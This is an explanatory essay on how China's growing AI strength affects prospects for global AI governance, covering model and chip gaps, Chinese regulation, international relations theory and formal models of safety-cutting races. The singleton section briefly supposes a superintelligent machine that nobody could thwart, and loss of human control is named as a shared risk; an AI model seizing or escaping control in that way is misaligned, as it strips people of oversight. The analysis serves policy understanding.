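# China's rise and the prospects for global governance of AI

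## What does China's rise have to do with global governance of AI?

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules that bind the states able to develop the technology, with a way to check that they comply. No such rules exist, though governments have issued declarations, opened dialogues and passed laws for their own territory. Whether they can go further depends largely on the United States and China, because most of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date) work in one country or the other.

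Writers on AI draw opposite conclusions from China's growing strength. Some argue that it makes common rules impossible, because nobody can force so strong a state to obey them. Others argue that it makes common rules possible, or even necessary, because rules without China would achieve little. Those who expect no agreement also tend to expect spending on AI to keep rising.

### How the argument arose

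In the 1990s and 2000s, many American politicians expected China to converge on liberal institutions. President Clinton (2000) made this case in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, when he asked Congress for permanent normal trade relations with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* presents the speech as the clearest statement of his theory. Clinton expected WTO membership to subject important Chinese decisions to an international body with binding dispute settlement. He also expected private firms to replace the state as employer and landlord, and people with economic freedom to demand a greater say in politics. He compared Chinese efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Later retellings tend to omit his concession that membership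 guaranteed neither political reform nor Chinese respect for global rules.

China joined the WTO and grew much richer, and the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a Chinese internet under complete state control, with extensive censorship.

China's cabinet, the State Council, made AI a national project in July 2017 when it released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. *Full Translation* (2017), DigiChina's English version, sets out three steps. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan; reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, with an industry worth 400 billion; and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth one trillion.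 Related industries were to be worth roughly ten times as much at each date. Both sides of the later argument can quote the plan. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and a means of protecting national security, but it also warned of safety risks, called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, set 2025 as the date for a first body of AI law and security assessment, and urged China to take an active part in managing AI globally.

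The present rivalry dates from the following years, when Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Diplomacy has continued. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting in Shenzhen that left disputes over chips unresolved. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten the export controls again.

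### What is rising

"China's rise" covers at least three developments, and one can advance without the others. One is technological capability, meaning the ability to build frontier AI and the hardware it runs on. The 2017 plan listed core algorithms, high-end chips and basic theory among the things China lacked. Six years later, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American research institute RAND, reported that the experts it consulted still thought a major Chinese breakthrough highly unlikely, though they allowed that China might do better than the United States at fitting existing AI into workplaces and weapons. This forecast dates from the first year of widely available chatbots and is weak evidence of China's capability now.

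State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including by mobilising resources and making firms obey. China's 2017 AI plan cites the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". But companies also deserve credit for Chinese AI. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and the plan itself leaves the choice of technical route to companies. The state can still discipline these firms. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China imposes strict, binding rules on algorithms and generative AI, but that officials have already relaxed some of them for fear of stifling the industry.

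Diplomatic weight is the ability to win other governments' support. In 2026 Xi offered to help developing countries build up their AI and proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These offers are evidence of ambition, but the number of governments that accept them would show how much diplomatic weight China has.

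How China's rise affects AI governance depends on which kind of strength is growing. Capability lets China develop AI without anyone's permission. State capacity helps it withstand foreign pressure, but also helps it keep its promises, since a government that cannot control its own firms cannot carry out a treaty that restricts them. Diplomatic weight could help it gather other countries behind a common set of rules or a rival set.

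### Four outcomes that are often confused

Something similar is true of "cooperation on AI", a phrase that covers arrangements with little in common.

The least demanding form of global governance is a communication channel, which lets governments warn or question each other in an emergency but doesn't limit what anyone builds. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, along with a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Some observers likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

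The Shenzhen meeting may have produced an early bilateral agreement on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is only the American account. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a much more general one, in which Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work in practice.

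A universal regime with verification, meaning methods for one state to check that another keeps an agreement, is a much larger undertaking. In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Less than a year later, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the search for a single institution had faded. The paper expects a "regime complex" of overlapping bodies with different members and no central authority. It expects them to rely at first on non-binding declarations because treaties on many AI issues will be out of reach for some time. Such a patchwork could help with standards and shared science without limiting what a determined state builds. *The AI power paradox* (2023),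 by the AI entrepreneur Suleyman and a co-author, argues that patchworks must fail because AI is so easy to copy that its governance "can have no gaps".

The number of states that must join a global governance regime depends on how many can build the technology. If only two could, a treaty between them with inspections would bind every state able to break it, and would count as full global governance. Each additional state that acquires the ability, through research or theft, must also join.

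The last outcome is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world government, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. A singleton differs from a treaty, whose members remain free to break it or withdraw. One could form even if every negotiation failed, because a state with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop the others from catching up.

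Much of the disagreement over evidence comes from switching between these four. The channel of September 2026 doesn't disprove the view that verified limits on AI are impossible, and the lack of verified limits doesn't count against someone who predicted only a channel.

### The two arguments

The pessimist's case concerns verified common rules, and it runs as follows.

1. Common rules on frontier AI work only if they bind every state able to develop it.
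2. China is such a state, or soon will be, and it can refuse rules that others write.
3. No other state can coerce China into accepting them at a tolerable cost.
4. China and the United States do not trust each other to keep a voluntary promise.
5. A state that nobody can coerce, and that doubts its rival's word, will not accept binding limits.
6. Therefore no common rules will follow.

*The AI power paradox* gives the usual argument for the fourth premise. It argues that both governments see AI as a zero-sum game and fear the other's lead more than the technology, so either would see a pause as unilateral disarmament. They therefore race, each speeding up because it expects the other to. This is an interpretation of the two governments' motives from August 2023, and those motives can change.

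The fifth premise is the easiest to challenge. States that distrust each other can still make an agreement if each can verify the other's compliance, so the argument holds only if verification of AI will not work. One reason it might not, according to Pavel and colleagues, is that AI lacks the chokepoints on which the control of nuclear weapons relies, meaning scarce inputs that authorities can monitor and withhold. American policy is at least partly based on the opposite assumption, since export controls on advanced chips make sense only if those chips are a chokepoint of some kind.

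The optimist replies with a different set of premises.

1. Rules on a dangerous technology last only with the consent of the states able to break them.
2. Where frontier AI is concerned there are now two such states, the United States and China.
3. Each has reason to fear the technology itself, whoever builds it, because of accidents, misuse or loss of human control.
4. Two states that share a fear can agree on limits, provided that each can check on the other.
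5. Therefore common rules are possible.

Officials' statements offer some evidence for the third premise. Bessent told an audience in New York that the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But such statements are easy to make, and in the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The second premise may also stop being true if models spread as easily as Suleyman and his co-author believe. Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is only that common rules are possible, and they may never be written. The bolder claim, that China's strength makes common rules necessary, means only that rules without China would fail.

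Verification matters to both arguments, and both start from almost the same premise, that nobody can impose rules on a state that is able to break them. They disagree about what such a state fears most. The pessimist is probably right if it fears its rival's lead above all, but the optimist has a case if it comes to fear the technology more.

The pessimist's second premise also refers to China, though it could equally refer to the United States. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump announced that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi had spent the year calling for international cooperation. Xi's position does not prove good faith, since a country that is behind stands to gain from rules that slow the leader. But China's strength cannot fully explain the absence of common rules, because the United States, the stronger power, also rejects them.

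### Why the dispute matters for money

Capital escalation is growth in AI investment in which the returns or rivalry from one round lead to a larger next round. The idea has two uses that are easy to confuse.

The older one belongs to accelerationism, whose best-known writer is the British philosopher Nick Land. Accelerationists who follow him treat capital as a self-amplifying process in which profits pay for better machines, better machines raise profits, and human institutions gradually lose the power to interrupt the cycle. This is a thesis about what capital is, so no single set of accounts could confirm it.

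The other use can be measured, usually by capital spending, the money that firms put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A rising total is not enough to show escalation, because spending can rise for outside reasons such as cheap credit. Spending escalates only while each round leads firms to spend more in the next, so that the ratio between rounds stays above one. Suppose that firms spend 100 this year, and that the returns, or the fear of falling behind, lead them to spend 130 next year. If the same ratio holds, they will spend 169 the year after. If each 100 leads to only 80, spending falls to 64 over the same period and the process dies down.

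China contributes to this feedback through rivalry. A government that expects no agreement has reason to subsidise its AI firms, or at least to leave them alone, since restraint would give its rival the lead. Investors who foresee this will expect political support for further spending. Rivalry also drives one scenario in Pavel and colleagues' report, in which Washington takes control of AI development and other governments launch their own programmes for fear of being left behind. Bessent reasoned similarly after Shenzhen, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

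The lack of an agreement does not guarantee more spending, though. Returns may still disappoint, or electricity and chips may run short. An agreement slows investment only if it limits something that costs money, such as the size of data centres or the computing power used to train a model. The understanding on military decisions sets no such limit, and Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition.

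## How strong has China become in AI?

Both arguments depend on China being able to build frontier AI, now or soon. By late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. China is much further behind in the chips used to train and run those models, though it generates far more electricity than the United States. Its government also has firm legal control over AI services that reach the Chinese public.

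### Models

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the most commonly cited estimate, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. The data end in December 2025.

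China's lag depends a good deal on when it is measured. In July 2025 Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145, just above a Google model that was four months older. At the end of the year new models from two other Chinese firms, DeepSeek and Moonshot, scored no higher than Qwen3-235B, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. Measured against the same older Google model, the lag had grown from four months to more than eight. To smooth out such jumps, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare curves fitted to each side's releases.

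American government testers have arrived at similar figures. In June 2026, the Chinese firm Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. According to a second-hand report in Inc. Russia, an earlier American evaluation had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

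In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a narrower comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It compares two Chinese open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, with closed American models, which users can access only through the developer.

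The institute first set 70 short tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and others meant for specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute concluded from these results that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than even a seven-month-old American model that was not at the frontier. The institute also considers the network test weaker evidence, since it has few such networks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about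 other abilities.

Meanwhile, in April 2026, two of the best American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that the institute had seen. It did not claim that open models would repeat these gains on the same schedule, and a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that they still had far to go. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete, working attack. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it six to seven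 months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

All these cyber studies except the test of K3 measure the lag of open models behind closed ones, which differs from China's lag behind the United States. The two lags are similar at present because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed, and OpenAI has released an open model. If an American firm published a better open model tomorrow, the gap between open and closed models would shrink without China becoming any stronger. Epoch AI also reports that open models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, but that doesn't show that China's lag has fallen from seven months to four.

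Percentages can mislead even more. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, down from 15 per cent earlier in 2026. It cites the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading American one 65, a difference of 28 per cent. On an easy test all good models score near the top, so the gap looks small. The Artificial Analysis index had also recently added tests on which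 Chinese models do worse. Months are a better unit because they at least refer to something outside the test.

Public release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its firms could not follow American ones closely. Much of the benefit of following is thought to come from distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The estimate starts with computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated from past trends that the American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that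 distillation cuts that lead by about half. The evidence for distillation's effect is thin, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it.

If the estimate is even roughly right, some of China's present capability depends on access to American models, and American firms are now trying to cut off that access. Tom's Hardware suggests that these efforts, along with tighter rules on renting chips abroad, could widen the lag to nine months. This projection fits poorly with Bloomberg Intelligence's account of a closing gap, but neither source describes China as having caught up.

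China's government and firms are also competing on other measures. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan described several simultaneous races, with China putting much of its effort into efficient models, wide adoption and machines that act in the physical world. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study for the commission that advises Congress on China, makes a similar point and leaves open whether China chose this course or adapted to a shortage of chips. Advertised prices suggest that the efficiency is real. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

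### Chips, computing power and electricity

Estimates of the American advantage in compute differ by a factor of about three, mostly because they count different things. ChinaTalk estimates a ratio of 16 to one between the two countries' top laboratories, even including the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries overall. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the national ratio at only five to one, and notes that both countries' chips are spread over many companies and uses. China would have about 17 per cent of the two countries' combined compute at a ratio of five to one, and about 6 per cent at 16 to one. Its share of the world total would be lower in either case, since other countries own AI chips too.

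The large difference in compute amounts to a lag of only months because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A laboratory with a fraction of its rival's chips is therefore only a few steps behind, and it can save compute by copying methods that have already worked elsewhere.

China has made progress with its own chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was catching up in processing power and the speed at which it moves data, but that major bottlenecks remained. One is equipment, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and it cannot sell them to China. According to Chan, Beijing is responding by trying to bring nearly every major part of the supply chain into China. DeepSeek is helping by rewriting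 its software to run on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so that it depends less on chips from the American company Nvidia.

Chinese AI firms' behaviour is a better guide to China's progress in making its own chips than chipmakers' announcements. These firms have long rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. When Washington tightened the rules on such rentals, Zhipu allegedly delayed its releases, according to Tom's Hardware. A firm with enough good domestic chips would not have needed to do so. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the American restrictions also make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

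China's lead is in electricity, of which it generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, gives several reasons to doubt the commentators who expect this to decide the contest. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, the supply per person is smaller than in the United States, and more power cannot make up for missing chips and memory. Cheap power helps a little now by making less efficient chips affordable to run. It would help much more if China solved its chip problem, because Chinese firms could then expand their data centres faster than American firms that have to wait for a grid connection.

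The evidence on researchers is mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them are staying to work there. But most of those who left have not returned. Qian notes that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

### What the government can make firms do

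China regulates AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, extended the system to chatbots. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of swaying opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. The chatbot's content must uphold "core socialist values", which in practice means avoiding politically forbidden subjects as well as, for example, discrimination and false information. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material.

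China's rules on human-like AI services, including companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. Before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, would disable custom human-like agents to comply.

The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop a model but do not offer it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without registering it under these rules. An agreement to limit frontier AI would probably have to cover development before public release, so Beijing would need new rules on training and data centres. It could build on its existing regulator, which knows the main firms and can keep their products off the market.

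The government can use similar powers to mobilise for a race. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan of capital. In 2025, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency that registers chatbots was thus also steering demand towards domestic chips. If Beijing required every large data centre to report how it used its chips, officials could use the reports to enforce a ceiling on training, or to find spare chips and assign them to a national project.

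This control has limits. Mint describes a Chinese market with over 1,100 language models and a price war that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. A government that directed every firm's investment would be unlikely to plan so much duplication. Beijing seems better at forbidding or funding things than at coordinating what companies build. The power to forbid is more useful for a treaty, but it works only on firms and gives other countries no assurance about what the state itself might do in secret.

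### Research ties with other countries

Some evidence about China's influence on other countries comes from scientific papers. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) collected almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million papers in other fields that cite them. They counted how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote papers together and cited each other.

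Raw counts would favour countries that publish a lot, so the study compares them with chance. For each year the researchers generated 500 random networks in which every country kept, on average, its actual number of partners and its actual total of joint papers or citations. They then calculated

z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation of the random links.

A score above 2 means two countries work together clearly more than would be expected from their size. France wrote 52 joint papers with Tunisia and 198 with Italy in 2021, but these made up almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's collaborations and only 5 per cent of Italy's.

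Since 2000, the number of joint papers by China and the United States has grown more slowly than their output would predict, although they have published more together than any other pair of countries since 2008. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

Over the longer period, though, a large group of countries moved closer to China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also moved away from the United States, while Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both powers. The main pattern held when Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways of generating the random networks, although a few countries changed groups.

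The study expresses concern that this division will make common regulation harder, and hope that countries with ties to both sides can act as bridges. Its data do not test either idea. They cover research co-authorship rather than government decisions, and the AI papers stop in 2021, before the export controls on advanced chips and before chatbots became widely available. The study is better evidence that China was attracting research partners before the present rivalry than that governments will follow China's lead now.

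### Which strength matters to which argument

The lag in models matters most to the argument about racing. A leader that is seven months ahead can slow down for some months before its rival catches up, but one that believes the gap is 3 per cent will think it has no time to do so. A follower also has a reason to race, because half a year looks like a gap it can close. What governments believe about the lag may affect their decisions more than its true size does.

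The United States' leverage over China in AI depends on how much China needs foreign chips. This bears on the pessimist's third premise, that no country can coerce China without unacceptable harm to itself. While Chinese laboratories need foreign chips, Washington can withhold them or offer them in return for China accepting limits on AI. This leverage has not stopped China from building strong models, but it would be much weaker once Huawei and its suppliers could meet Chinese demand for chips.

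The Chinese government's control over its companies would help it enforce limits on AI. A government that can get ByteDance to withdraw a product can probably get it to observe a limit on training, once a law covers training. But Beijing might not let foreign inspectors confirm this, and its control over companies could also help it keep inspectors out.

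## Why might a stronger China make global governance less likely?

Since 1945 the United States has done more than any other country to write and enforce the rules of the world economy. If common rules need such a sponsor, China's rise weakens them even when China behaves well, because the sponsor loses power relative to everyone else. Other pessimistic arguments rest on how nearly equal rivals behave, or on doubts that either government would let outsiders inspect its AI.

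### Rules without a leader

Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and stable international economy is most likely when one state, the hegemon, is far more powerful than the rest. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) distinguishes two versions. In one, the economist Charles Kindleberger reasoned from public goods such as economic stability, which benefit countries whether or not they contribute. A small country knows that its contribution will hardly change the outcome, so it leaves the work to others, and in a world of small countries nobody does enough. Only a very large country has both the power and the motive to act alone. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

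Kindleberger's standard example was the financial crisis of 1931, which began in Austria and spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) writes that the world had no lender of last resort, someone who would supply cash to stop a panic. The Bank for International Settlements was new and too small. Britain thought itself too weak to lend more to Central Europe, and the United States and France had not yet accepted that they had international duties.

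The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted this reasoning but put more weight on security. A dominant state can open its markets without fearing that its partners' growth will endanger it, and it can entice or compel others to open theirs. In the chapter on money in *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), Gilpin calls the years from 1914 to 1944 an interregnum between British and American leadership.

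The theory extends easily to AI. Protection from an AI catastrophe would be a public good in Kindleberger's sense, and a state with an overwhelming lead could supply it by offering chips and models only to governments that accepted its rules. A strong China undermines this arrangement because a government that disliked the American terms could buy from China instead.

However, the theory has a poor record of prediction. In the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all expected American decline to bring instability and closed markets. Some fifteen years later, Krasner and Webb checked this prediction and found that the American share of output among the mostly rich countries of the OECD had fallen from 57.7 per cent in 1953 to 40.4 per cent in 1970, but international trade was still growing faster than the world economy. This is stronger evidence against the forecast than against the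 theory, because the American share barely fell after 1970. It was 39.8 per cent in 1986, and the United States still had by far the largest economy in the world.

Robert Keohane gave the best-known reply in his book *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that American power helped to explain the institutions of the 1950s and 1960s, but argued that institutions can outlast the hegemon that set them up. They make agreements easier to negotiate, let members see how the others are behaving and give each member a reputation to lose. Maintaining an institution is also easier than creating one, so states that would never have founded it may still choose to stay.

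Keohane's argument gives less reason for optimism about AI than about trade. The trade rules already existed when the American lead began to shrink, but no binding institution for frontier AI exists yet, so a weaker United States and a stronger China would have to build one as rivals.

Still, a hegemon must be willing to lead as well as able to. According to hegemonic stability theory, Britain was no longer able to lead between the world wars, and the United States was unwilling. The United States may be similarly unwilling today, given Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI. A weaker China would make it easier for the United States to lead, but it wouldn't make the US government more willing to do so.

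### Parity and the other side's gains

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), is about war more than rules. It holds that the danger of war is greatest when a challenger dissatisfied with the existing order nears parity with the dominant state. A challenger that is far behind does not start a war because it cannot win. As it catches up, it begins to have a chance, while the dominant state may conclude that its own chances will only get worse. This contradicts an older view that equality between great powers keeps the peace because neither can be confident of winning.

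The risk of war matters for governance because a government that expects a war has good reason to hide its best systems from inspectors. But Organski meant parity in national power as a whole, including population, economic productivity and the government's ability to mobilise both, so a lag of several months in AI models is not parity in his sense. His theory also requires the rising power to be dissatisfied. China has one obvious grievance over AI, the American controls on chips, and Washington could ease them without China becoming any weaker.

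Short of war, a state may reject a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit its rival more. Joseph Grieco made this argument about relative gains in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). Today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, so a state watches the gap as well as its own gain. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the difference. Suppose that an agreement on AI is worth 3 to China and 5 to the United States. If k is 1, the agreement has a value of 3 − 2 = 1 for China, which signs. If k is 2, the value is 3 − 4 = −1, and China refuses although it would have gained.

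Most conceivable limits on AI would favour one side. A freeze on compute at present levels would preserve the American advantage, while an equal ceiling for both countries would remove it. China's growth makes this problem worse, because American concessions are riskier when China is stronger.

Negotiators can sometimes balance an uneven deal by adding something to it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. How much a state minds a partner gaining more than it does (k) also depends on the partner. Webb and Krasner note that during the Cold War the United States let Western Europe and Japan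 depart from free trade because it wanted to keep them on its side against the Soviet Union. By the same logic, rivalry with China could make it easier for the United States to agree on AI rules with its allies but harder to reach an agreement with China.

The relative-gains argument is weakest when the benefit of cooperating is avoiding a shared disaster. If both countries would lose everything, neither comes out ahead by letting it happen. The hope of winning first could still drive them towards disaster.

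### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this hope into a simple mathematical model. Several teams, which can stand for states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

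score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or hostility. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

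Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff as well. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

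s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or more simply s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting its rival to overtake. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With hostility of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 can maintain safety of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader keeps its safety at 0.8, the second team could overtake with safety of almost 0.7. It would prefer that outcome, which it values at almost 0.7, to a win by the leader, which it values at 0.4. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If hostility is only 0.1, however, a leader ahead by 0.1 can maintain complete safety, and the risk is zero.

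| Hostility (e) | Risk with a lead of 0.4 | Risk with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 90% |

The race becomes dangerous when the leader's advantage is smaller than the level of hostility between the rivals. A pessimist who points to China's progress must therefore also show that there is hostility. At an exact tie, even slight hostility makes disaster certain, an odd result that comes from assuming that any advantage, however small, guarantees victory.

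These percentages are not forecasts. The lead and the hostility have no units outside the model, so China's lag of four to nine months cannot be converted into a value of Δ. The model also assumes that a team without precautions will certainly cause a disaster, which many AI researchers would dispute.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in their model, every additional team raises the risk when capabilities are public. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and hostility is at its maximum, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with three. If neither of the two teams knew any capability, even its own, the risk would be 50 per cent. Knowing capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns its rival is close can see that cutting corners could decide the race.

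### What later models change

The result about knowledge depends on how far luck matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model of two states with scores k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

P = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, about 73 per cent when m is 10, and practically always when m is 100. Where m is very low, cutting corners hardly improves the odds, so both states choose complete safety however close they are. A narrow lead and a hostile rival are then not enough to produce a dangerous race. Governments must also believe that a small advantage in performance will settle it.

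Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness and hostility are both high. But in their simulation with hostility of 0.9, openness is safer once decisiveness (m) falls below about 6. States that discover they are far behind compete less hard, which lowers the risk by more than the recklessness of states that discover they are close raises it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode fits the model well, but the researchers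 chose it as an illustration, so it is not a test of the model.

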